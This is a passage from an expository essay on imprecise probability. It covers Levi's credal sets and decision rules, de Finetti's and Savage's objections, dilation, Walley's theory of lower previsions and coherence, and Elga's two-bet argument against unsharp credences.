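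If belief is divided in this way, two people with the same evidence can have different credal sets because their commitments differ. Keynes had hoped that logic would settle which commitment is right. Levi thought it could not, and concluded that people must be able to revise their commitments when they have good reason to.

### Is there a hidden number?

De Finetti had a simpler explanation of why people hesitate to give a single probability. Vicig and Seidenfeld (2011), in *Bruno de Finetti and Imprecision*, trace it to a 1931 essay. There he accepted that people often know their own opinions only roughly, but pointed out that every measured quantity is also known only roughly. Just as physicists calculate as if a length had an exact value, de Finetti replaced his own "vague, elusive mood" with that of an imaginary person who could grade every belief exactly.

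He also thought working with ranges was of little use. Suppose the probability that a doctor will visit is between 0.80 and 0.95, and the probability that the doctor will cure the patient, given a visit, is between 0.25 and 0.40. The probability of both is then between 0.20 and 0.38, so we learn little more than that a cure is doubtful.

De Finetti and Savage returned to the question in 1962 with an example about a triangle. If you know only its longest and shortest sides, you can work out only upper and lower limits for its area. For illustration, if those sides are 5 and 3, the third side is between 3 and 5, so the area is between about 4.1 and 7.2. The triangle still has a definite area. In de Finetti's view, limits like those Keynes had calculated using Boole's method likewise show that the starting information does not fix the probability, not that the probability is indeterminate.

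The analogy is persuasive only if a person's opinion, like the third side of a triangle, exists whether or not anyone has measured it. But a person who has considered all the evidence about rain may have no further opinion to discover. Savage himself became less sure, and in a footnote added to his book in 1972 he called it "tempting" to represent someone who is unsure by a set of probability measures, especially a convex one.

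Levi (1985), in *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, argued that the black box analogy conflates two different states. A belief is imprecise if the person has, or is committed to having, a single probability that nobody has fully identified. The functions in the set are then competing guesses about what is in the box, and at most one is right. A belief is indeterminate if the person is not committed to any single probability, in which case the box contains the whole set.

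Levi claimed that even a superhuman reasoner with perfect self-knowledge should sometimes have an indeterminate belief. Declining to give a number may come from "a very clear and cool judgment" that the evidence would make any number arbitrary. Defenders of single probabilities can admit that real people are forgetful, confused and bad at arithmetic, but Levi replied that this is true of people under any standard of rationality.

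Levi also argued from how people change their minds. Suppose you give a hypothesis a probability of 0.2, a colleague gives it 0.8, and you come to think that your starting point needs defending. *Indeterminate Probability and Change of View* (Levi 2002) argues that you can examine the question fairly only from a position that rules out neither opinion. Someone who must always have a single probability can move from 0.2 to 0.8, or to 0.5, but can never leave the choice among them open. Levi compared this requirement to forbidding people to suspend judgement about whether a hypothesis is true.

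Giving each opinion equal weight is itself a definite opinion, and your colleague may dispute it as much as the original 0.2. So even if a defender of single probabilities uses 0.5 to express doubt between the opinions, the same doubt arises about how to weight them. Levi's argument is strongest for people who really are reconsidering their starting point, and it does not show that everyone with thin evidence has to be doing so.

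### Choosing with a credal set

Levi's decision rule first limits a rational person to E-admissible options, which are those that maximize expected utility under at least one probability function in the credal set. If several options remain, the person may use a further test to choose between them. The test Levi discussed most is security. In *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, Levi (1999) took this to mean choosing the option whose lowest expectation is highest.

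In Ellsberg's three-colour urn, the probability of black, *b*, lies between 0 and 2/3. The results for the four bets are as follows.

| Bet | Expectation | Lowest | Highest | Best of its pair when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (red) | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | *b* is at most 1/3 |
| II (black) | 100*b* | 0 | 66.7 | *b* is at least 1/3 |
| III (red or yellow) | 100 − 100*b* | 33.3 | 100 | *b* is at most 1/3 |
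| IV (black or yellow) | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | *b* is at least 1/3 |

Both bets in each pair are E-admissible, so expected utility does not decide between them. Security then favours I and IV, the typical choices, as the maxmin rule did. Security must mean the lowest expectation here, because the worst payoff is $0 for every bet.

Levi saw no reason why someone with an indeterminate belief should have to use the same probability function in both decisions, as a person with a single hidden probability would.

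He also denied that the typical choices break the sure-thing principle. That principle is about preferences, and for Levi a person prefers I to II only if I has the higher expectation under every function in the set. Here the functions disagree, so the person chooses I without preferring it. Someone who would give up money to have I instead of II may find this distinction unconvincing, since in practice their choice looks just like a preference. Levi can point to the case where the person makes both choices together. I with IV pays exactly $100 whichever ball comes up, and so does II with III, so the two packages are equal in security. If the person had a fixed preference for I over II and for IV over III, we would expect them to choose the first package.

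Another of Levi's examples shows why he applied E-admissibility before security. You may bet on either of two candidates in an election, winning $55 if yours is elected and losing $45 if not, or you may decline to bet. Your credal set contains every probability from 0 to 1 for each candidate's victory. If the first candidate's probability is *x*, the bets have expected values, in dollars, of 100*x* − 45 and 55 − 100*x*. At least one of these is always $5 or more, so declining is never best and is not E-admissible. A person who maximized the lowest expected value would decline, because each bet's expected value could be as low as −$45.

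If only the first bet is available, declining is E-admissible because it is best whenever *x* is below 0.45, and declining also offers more security. The same is true of the second bet. You may therefore decline either bet when it is offered alone, but not when you can choose between them. Levi accepted this because he did not think that choices have to reveal a single ranking of the options. Others find this unacceptable. Peter Walley later allowed any option that no single alternative beats under every probability function, so his rule permits declining even when both bets are available.

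Levi's theory permits the typical Ellsberg choices but does not predict them, because he did not require anyone to use the security test. People who do use it can be more cautious than the person in the example of Ellsberg's rule. If every composition of Urn I is possible, they would rather bet on red from an urn known to hold one red ball in 100 than on red from Urn I. They can avoid this only by starting with a narrower credal set or using a different test.

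### Convexity and independence

Levi required credal sets to be convex because he thought of them as a way to suspend judgement between conflicting opinions. Weighted averages of two probability functions have, he wrote, "all the earmarks of potential resolutions of the conflict", and someone suspending judgement should not rule out a possible resolution.

Convexity can affect what a person may do. Suppose the election bets now win you $45 or lose you $55, and one expert gives the first candidate a probability of 0.2 while another gives 0.8. Each expert would recommend a bet with an expected value of $25 by their own probability. If your set contains only their two opinions, you are not allowed to decline both bets. Adding the average, 0.5, allows you to decline, because both bets have an expected value of −$5 at that probability. It seems reasonable to be allowed to decline when the experts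 disagree this sharply, which is a point in favour of convexity.

Averaging two probability functions can destroy an independence that both share. Let A and B be heads on the first and second tosses of a bent coin. One function gives each a probability of 0.2 and treats them as independent, so the probability of both is 0.04. Another also treats them as independent but gives each 0.8, so the probability of both is 0.64. Their average gives A and B 0.5 each, so independence would require the probability of both to be 0.25, but it is (0.04 + 0.64)/2, or 0.34. Under the average, heads on the first toss raises the probability of heads on the second from 0.5 to 0.68. If a credal set must include such averages, a person who is certain that the tosses are independent, and unsure only about the bend, will have a credal set containing functions under which the tosses are dependent.

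The economist and psychologist Duncan Luce raised this problem with Levi in the 1970s, and many others have repeated it. Levi replied that when beliefs are indeterminate, we should ask whether learning B changes the credal set for A as a whole. In this example it does not. The averages of the two functions give A every probability from 0.2 to 0.8. Conditioning on B changes the probability that each average gives A, but together the averages still cover the same range, so B is irrelevant to A in Levi's sense.

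The reply preserves only a weaker kind of independence than the person started with. Someone who is sure that the tosses are independent can express this with a set containing just the two functions, but not with a convex set that contains both. The case for including every average is also incomplete, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Levi never clearly explained why these averages, and only these, should count as resolutions. In 2007 he still endorsed convexity, but left newer objections from Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane for another occasion.

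### When learning widens belief

Conditioning narrowed the forecaster's range, but it can also widen a range, an effect known as dilation. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin where you cannot see it, and you know nothing about the colour of a card in a sealed envelope. In your credal set, the probability of heads is 1/2, the probability that the card is black takes every value from 0 to 1, and the two events are independent. A friend who has seen both truthfully tells you that the coin landed heads if and only if the card is black.

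If a function gives black a probability of *s*, it gives heads with a black card *s*/2 and tails with a card of another colour (1 − *s*)/2. Only these two cases are left, and their probabilities add up to 1/2, so the new probability of heads is (*s*/2)/(1/2), which is *s*. Since *s* can be anything from 0 to 1, so can the probability of heads. Learning something true has changed your belief about a fair coin from exactly 1/2 to completely indeterminate.

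This is less strange than it looks. If you had been 90 per cent sure that the card was black, you would now be 90 per cent sure of heads, and nobody would object. To stay at 1/2, you would have to treat black as having a probability of 1/2, an opinion you did not hold. All the functions in your set gave heads a probability of 1/2, but they already disagreed about the probability of heads given what your friend told you.

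The change is still awkward because you can foresee it. Had your friend said that the coin and the card did not match, the probability of heads would have become 1 − *s*, which also runs from 0 to 1. Suppose you can buy a ticket for $40 that pays $100 on heads. Before your friend speaks, it has an expected gain of $10 under every function. Afterwards the expected gain runs from −$40 to $60, whichever message you hear, so you would not buy if you chose by security. You might therefore prefer not to hear the message, even though it is free. Ellsberg's rule had the same problem with Raiffa's coin. Levi can answer it better than Ellsberg could, because buying the ticket remains E-admissible after the message and security is optional. You may therefore keep to your original plan, though the theory does not require it.

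The philosopher Henry Kyburg avoided such cases by giving up conditioning. He also allowed indeterminate probabilities, but based them on known frequencies. If the frequency interval for a narrower class merely contained the interval for a broader class, he used the broader class's interval.

Levi illustrated the disagreement with two urns. Urn C holds 90 black balls and 10 white, and urn D holds 10 black and 90 white. Someone draws a ball from one of them, and you have no idea which. A black ball from C wins, and so does a white ball from D, so the probability of a win is 0.9 whichever urn it is. You then learn that the ball is black, so it wins only if it came from C. Kyburg would keep the probability of a win at 0.9, but if you condition every function in your set, it spreads to the whole range from 0 to 1.

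Levi objected that Kyburg had no justification for going from no idea which urn it was to 90 per cent confidence that it was C after one black ball. The calculation supports him, because conditioning gives exactly 0.9 only if the two urns were equally probable to begin with. Kyburg's answer is therefore the same as if he had applied the Principle of Indifference to the urns.

But Levi's alternative has its own drawback. A person who starts with complete indeterminacy can learn about the urn only by changing their confirmational commitment. If your credal set for urn C runs from 0 to 1, it will still do so after you draw a hundred black balls from the same urn, replacing each one, because a starting probability close enough to 0 can outweigh any amount of evidence. If it runs only from 0.01 to 0.99, four black balls raise the lower probability of C above 0.98. Levi thought that people should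 change their commitment by deliberating about the problem in front of them, but he admitted that how they should do so was a "very serious issue", which he did not resolve there.

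## Peter Walley: belief as buying and selling prices

The statistician Peter Walley started from people's choices about the prices at which they will buy or sell an uncertain reward. He asked what makes such prices consistent with one another, and arrived at nearly the same sets of probability functions that Levi had started from when he asked what a person who holds such a set may choose.

### From Smith to Walley

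In 1961, Cedric Smith replaced de Finetti's single fair price with a buying price and a higher selling price. But according to *An Ambiguous State Machine* (2025), he also argued that a person with a probability interval must act as if they held one fixed "medial" probability inside it, because otherwise a more complex set of bets could guarantee them a loss.

Peter Williams, at the University of Sussex, went further in a 1975 research report. He worked out a full theory of separate buying and selling prices, including prices for bets that lapse unless some condition holds, and proved the theorem that connects such prices to sets of probabilities. In an interview that Vicig and Seidenfeld quote, Williams recalled that de Finetti read the report but thought it too close to "formal logic". The report remained unpublished until 2007. By then Walley had developed the approach at length in *Statistical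 Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits that book with much of the popularity of the name "imprecise probability".

### Two prices for every gamble

In Walley's theory, a gamble is a bounded reward, positive or negative, whose size depends on how things turn out. The reward is measured in units of utility, so each extra unit is worth the same. A person's lower prevision for a gamble *f*, written *L*(*f*) here, is the highest price below which they are committed to buying it. Their upper prevision, *U*(*f*), is the lowest price above which they are committed to selling it. At exactly those prices, they may trade or not. For the forecaster's £10 ticket on rain, the lower prevision is £3 and the upper prevision is £6.

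Selling the ticket for £6 means receiving £6 and paying out whatever the ticket pays. That is the same as buying the gamble −*f* at a price of −£6, so

*U*(*f*) = −*L*(−*f*).

A theory of buying prices therefore also covers selling prices. For a ticket that pays 1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, the lower and upper previsions are the event's lower and upper probabilities. If the two previsions are equal for every gamble, they are de Finetti's fair prices.

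Pricing gambles, and not just events, can preserve judgements that would otherwise be lost. Walley (1999), in *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability*, gave the example of a football match. Someone judges that the home team is at least as likely not to win as to win, at least as likely to win as to draw, and at least as likely to draw as to lose. These judgements put the probability of a win between 1/3 and 1/2, of a draw between 1/4 and 1/2, and of a loss between 0 and 1/3. A gamble that pays 1 for a win and loses 1 for a draw can't have a negative expected value, because a win is judged at least as likely as a draw. But the bounds alone don't capture that judgement, because they allow probabilities of 1/3 for a win, 1/2 for a draw and 1/6 for a loss, which give the gamble an expected value of −1/6.

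### Sure loss, coherence and natural extension

Suppose exactly one of three outcomes, *a*, *b* and *c*, will happen, and a ticket on each pays 1. Someone's buying prices are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. If they buy all three tickets they pay 1.2 and collect 1, so they lose 0.2 for certain. (Strictly, they are committed only to paying slightly less than these prices, which still leaves a certain loss.)

Walley's first requirement, avoiding sure loss, rules this out. As Miranda sets out in *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions*, every finite list of gambles *f*₁, …, *f*ₙ must satisfy

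sup [(*f*₁ − *L*(*f*₁)) + … + (*f*ₙ − *L*(*f*ₙ))] ≥ 0.

Each term is the profit on one purchase, and "sup" is the highest total that any outcome yields or the outcomes approach. In the example, every outcome yields −0.2. Statisticians still use this test. *Possibilistic inferential models* (2025) applies it to a method that derives upper and lower probabilities from data, and finds that prices based on the method avoid sure loss whatever the data are.

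If the prices are instead 0.3 for *a*, 0.3 for *b* and 0.5 for a ticket on "*a* or *b*", they avoid sure loss, because a distribution of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 makes every purchase fair or better. They are still flawed, because the person would pay 0.6 in total for the separate tickets on *a* and *b* but only 0.5 for the third ticket, which pays exactly what those two pay together.

Coherence, the second requirement, excludes prices like these. It requires that for every *f*₀, *f*₁, …, *f*ₙ and every whole number *m* from 0 upwards,

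sup [(*f*₁ − *L*(*f*₁)) + … + (*f*ₙ − *L*(*f*ₙ)) − *m*(*f*₀ − *L*(*f*₀))] ≥ 0.

Let *f*₁ and *f*₂ be the tickets on *a* and *b*, let *f*₀ be the ticket on "*a* or *b*", and set *m* to 1. The payouts cancel, leaving −0.3 − 0.3 + 0.5 = −0.1 in every outcome, so the prices are incoherent. When *m* is 0, the condition reduces to avoiding sure loss.

The remedy is natural extension, which works out what the stated prices already imply about the price of any gamble *f*:

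*E*(*f*) = sup inf [*f* − *λ*₁(*g*₁ − *L*(*g*₁)) − … − *λ*ₙ(*g*ₙ − *L*(*g*ₙ))].

The *g*s are the gambles the person has priced, the *λ*s are the quantities bought (zero or more), "inf" refers to the worst outcome, and "sup" refers to the most favourable combination of purchases. *E*(*f*) is the highest price at which buying *f* is at least as good, in every outcome, as some set of purchases the person already accepts. For "*a* or *b*", buying one ticket on each gives a price of 0.6. No higher price follows, because the distribution 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 fits everything the person has said and gives "*a* or *b*" a probability of 0.6.

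The same method can be used to price new gambles. One that pays 4 on *a*, 2 on *b* and 1 on *c* is equivalent to a certain payment of 1 plus three tickets on *a* and one on *b*, so the person should pay up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.2 for it. They could coherently pay more, but only by adding an opinion they have not yet expressed. In this sense natural extension is the least committal way to complete a set of prices. It requires initial prices that avoid sure loss, because anyone who accepts a certain loss of 0.2, and every multiple of it, can justify paying any price for anything.

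Coherence is a weak requirement. A person who has watched a fair coin land ten thousand times can refuse to pay anything for a ticket on heads, and refuse to sell one for less than its full prize, and still be coherent. Walley accepted that rational beliefs must also fit the evidence.

### The envelope theorem

The corrected prices of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6 fit every distribution that gives *a* and *b* at least 0.3 each. Together these distributions form a triangle with the following corners, shown with the expected value each gives the gamble paying 4, 2 and 1.

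| Corner | *a* | *b* | *c* | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 2.2 |
| Second | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 3.4 |
| Third | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 2.6 |

The lowest value is 2.2, which matches the price from natural extension because of the envelope theorem. By this theorem, buying prices are coherent if and only if there is a single set of precise previsions whose lowest expected value for each gamble equals that gamble's price. If the person prices every gamble, exactly one closed convex set corresponds to the prices (a closed set includes its boundary). No set could produce the prices 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5, because any distribution that gives *a* and *b* at least 0.3 each gives "*a* or *b*" at least 0.6.

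The theorem extends de Finetti's betting argument from single probabilities to sets, without assuming that people buy and sell at one price. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal appendix* points out that a full list of fair prices identifies one probability function, whereas several different sets can produce the same buying prices. For example, adding all the weighted averages of a set's members to the set doesn't change any price.

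### What still separates Walley from Levi

For Levi, those averages matter as possible resolutions of a conflict. Walley saw no behavioural significance in convexity, at least when a set is considered on its own. Each was right about his own theory, because Levi and Walley used different decision rules.

In Walley's theory, a person prefers one option to another only if it has a higher expected value under every probability function in the set. An option is maximal if the person prefers no other option to it. Suppose the probability of *A* runs from 0.2 to 0.8, and the person can choose one of three things: a certain 0.45, a ticket that pays 1 if *A* happens, or a ticket that pays 1 if it does not. The first ticket is worth only 0.2 if *A* has a probability of 0.2, and the second is worth only 0.2 if *A* has a probability of 0.8. Neither ticket is worth more than 0.45 at every probability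 in the range, so the certain 0.45 is maximal. It is not E-admissible, though, because one of the tickets is worth at least 0.5 whatever the probability of *A*.

Levi's rule seems too strict to someone who wants to play safe. Walley's rule seems too lax to someone who objects that it allows 0.45, which is not the best choice under any probability function they take seriously. If you can toss a fair coin to decide which ticket to take, the toss is worth 0.5 under every function, so 0.45 is no longer maximal and Walley's rule excludes it too.

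Walley's rule also explains his attitude to convexity. When two experts gave a candidate probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, Levi had to add the average, 0.5, before a person could decline both election bets. Under Walley's rule, the person may decline both bets whether or not the average is included, because each expert thinks one of them is worse than declining.

Levi and Walley also differed about how much a model of belief has to capture. For Levi, a credal set was the person's state of belief. Walley thought that most models record only some of a person's dispositions to bet, so a gap between buying and selling prices may mean real indecision or just an unfinished assessment. He was also less troubled than Levi by beliefs that run from 0 to 1 and never respond to evidence. He called them "rather trivial models" and recommended starting instead from sets that are nearly uninformative.

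Walley differed from Williams on conditional previsions, which are prices for bets that are called off unless a condition holds. He added the principle that if you would accept a gamble after learning which of an exhaustive list of alternatives is true, whichever it is, you should accept it now. With a finite list Williams's theory gives the same result, but with an infinite one it may not. Suppose a machine independently picks two positive whole numbers, and you give each number a probability of zero. Whatever the first number is, only finitely many numbers are no larger, so after learning it you would pay 0.9 for a ticket that pays 1 if the second is larger. Likewise, after learning the second number, you would pay 0.9 for a ticket that pays 1 if the first is larger. Walley's principle commits you to buying both tickets now for 1.8, although at most one can win. His theory therefore excludes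 such opinions, while Williams's allows them. The drawback is that with infinitely many conditions, Walley's coherent conditional prices do not always correspond to a set of precise ones, whereas Williams's do.

### Do price gaps forfeit sure gains?

De Finetti and Savage objected in 1962 that people whose buying and selling prices differ will miss sure gains, even if they avoid sure losses. In their example a vendor offers 200 tickets. A hundred of them pay €100 if *A* happens and cost €1, €2 and so on up to €100. The other hundred have the same prices and pay €100 if *A* does not happen. (Vicig and Seidenfeld put the example into euros.)

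Someone who gives *A* a probability of 0.63 buys the 63 cheapest tickets on *A* and the 37 cheapest against it. According to de Finetti and Savage, someone who gives it an interval from 0.53 to 0.73 buys only the 53 cheapest on *A* and the 27 cheapest against it.

| Buyer | Total cost | Gain if *A* happens | Gain if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise, 0.63 | €2,719 | €3,581 | €981 |
| Interval, 0.53 to 0.73 | €1,809 | €3,491 | €891 |

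The precise buyer finishes €90 ahead either way because of twenty tickets that only this buyer takes, ten on each side. Together they cost €910 and pay €1,000 whatever happens.

Vicig and Seidenfeld reply that de Finetti and Savage have applied the wrong rule. You can judge each ticket separately and buy those that are better than nothing if you have a single probability, but with a set of probabilities you have to compare whole combinations of tickets. Together, the twenty tickets gain €90 under every function in the set, so buying 80 tickets without them is neither maximal nor E-admissible. The interval buyer may buy exactly what the precise buyer does. A buyer can even profit from this vendor without an opinion about *A*, since the 50 cheapest tickets on each side cost €2,550 and pay €5,000.

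This answers the objection as de Finetti and Savage put it. It depends, however, on seeing all the tickets at once.

### Elga's two bets

The philosopher Adam Elga removed that condition. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, imagined an offer of two bets on some hypothesis, such as rain tomorrow, one immediately after the other:

- Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it does not.
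- Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it does not.

You know that both offers are coming, you care only about money, and your opinion about rain will not change between them. Taking both bets earns $5 whether or not it rains, so Elga argued that no rational person would refuse both. Someone with a single probability would never refuse both, because A is favourable whenever the probability of rain is below 0.6 and B is favourable whenever it is above 0.4.

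If your probability instead runs from 0.1 to 0.8, bet A is worth anything from −$5 to $12.50, and bet B anything from −$7.50 to $10. Levi's and Walley's rules both make each bet optional when it is offered, so you may refuse A and then refuse B.

The reply to de Finetti and Savage would be to compare complete plans. Refusing both A and B is worth nothing and taking both is worth $5, so you should not plan to refuse both. But by the time B is offered, A is no longer available, and you can only take B or refuse it. The reply therefore works only if your earlier plan still binds you.

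Elga denied that refusing A obliges someone to take B. In his example, Sally cares only about money. In one situation she has refused A and is now offered B, while in another she is offered only B. Taking or refusing B has the same consequences for her in both, so rationality can't require her to take it in the first and leave her free to refuse it in the second. He thought a bare rule against breaking plans was no more plausible than a rule against breaking mirrors. Refusing A also shouldn't narrow Sally's range to 0.6 to 0.8 and so make her want B, because she has learned nothing new about the weather. Elga also considered valuing every bet at the midpoint of the range, here 0.45. But anyone who thinks the evidence is too thin for an exact probability should find an exact price of $45 for a $100 ticket just as hard to justify.

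Elga later withdrew part of his case. Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, defended the maxmin rule, under which only the lowest expected value counts, and Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, accepted that his argument does not work against it. A person who follows the rule and looks ahead can see that they will take B if they have taken A, because $5 for certain is better than a lowest expected value of −$5, and that they will refuse B if they have refused A. Their first choice is therefore between $5 and nothing, so they take A. Looking ahead does not settle the matter under Levi's rule or Walley's, because B remains optional whether or not they took A.

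Elga pointed out that the cautious rule sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information. In the case of the coin and the card, a person offered the $40 ticket on heads would pay up to $10 not to hear the friend's message.

Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, answers that imprecise belief is a kind of vagueness. One way to develop this view is to call an act irrational if it would be irrational on every way of making the belief precise. Refusing both bets then counts as irrational, even though nothing settles which bet you should take. But the typical choices in Ellsberg's three-colour urn also count as irrational, since they aren't rational under any precise probability. Anyone who adopted sets of probabilities to make sense of those choices would lose their reason for doing so.

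Others defend sticking to plans. People who do so never forgo the $5, which is a reason to be such a person even if you care only about money. Elga can reply that this gives Sally no reason to take B once A is no longer on offer. At this point the disagreement is no longer about probability, since philosophers have the same dispute over whether a resolution can ever bind someone who no longer benefits from keeping it.

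Another answer is to accept that refusing both bets is permissible, as Levi did in a similar case. The theory does not require anyone to forgo the $5, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that similar trouble arises wherever people can't rank their options. If you can't rank a violin against a painting, and a small scratch on the violin would not change that, you may swap the violin for the painting and later swap the painting for the same violin, now scratched. Each swap is permissible, but the two together leave you worse off. If that does not show that everyone must be able to rank violins against paintings, Elga's bets do not show that everyone must have a single probability of rain. Still, you could foresee the scratch before the first swap, just as you could foresee the $5, and a theory that permits both swaps does not explain why you should not make them.
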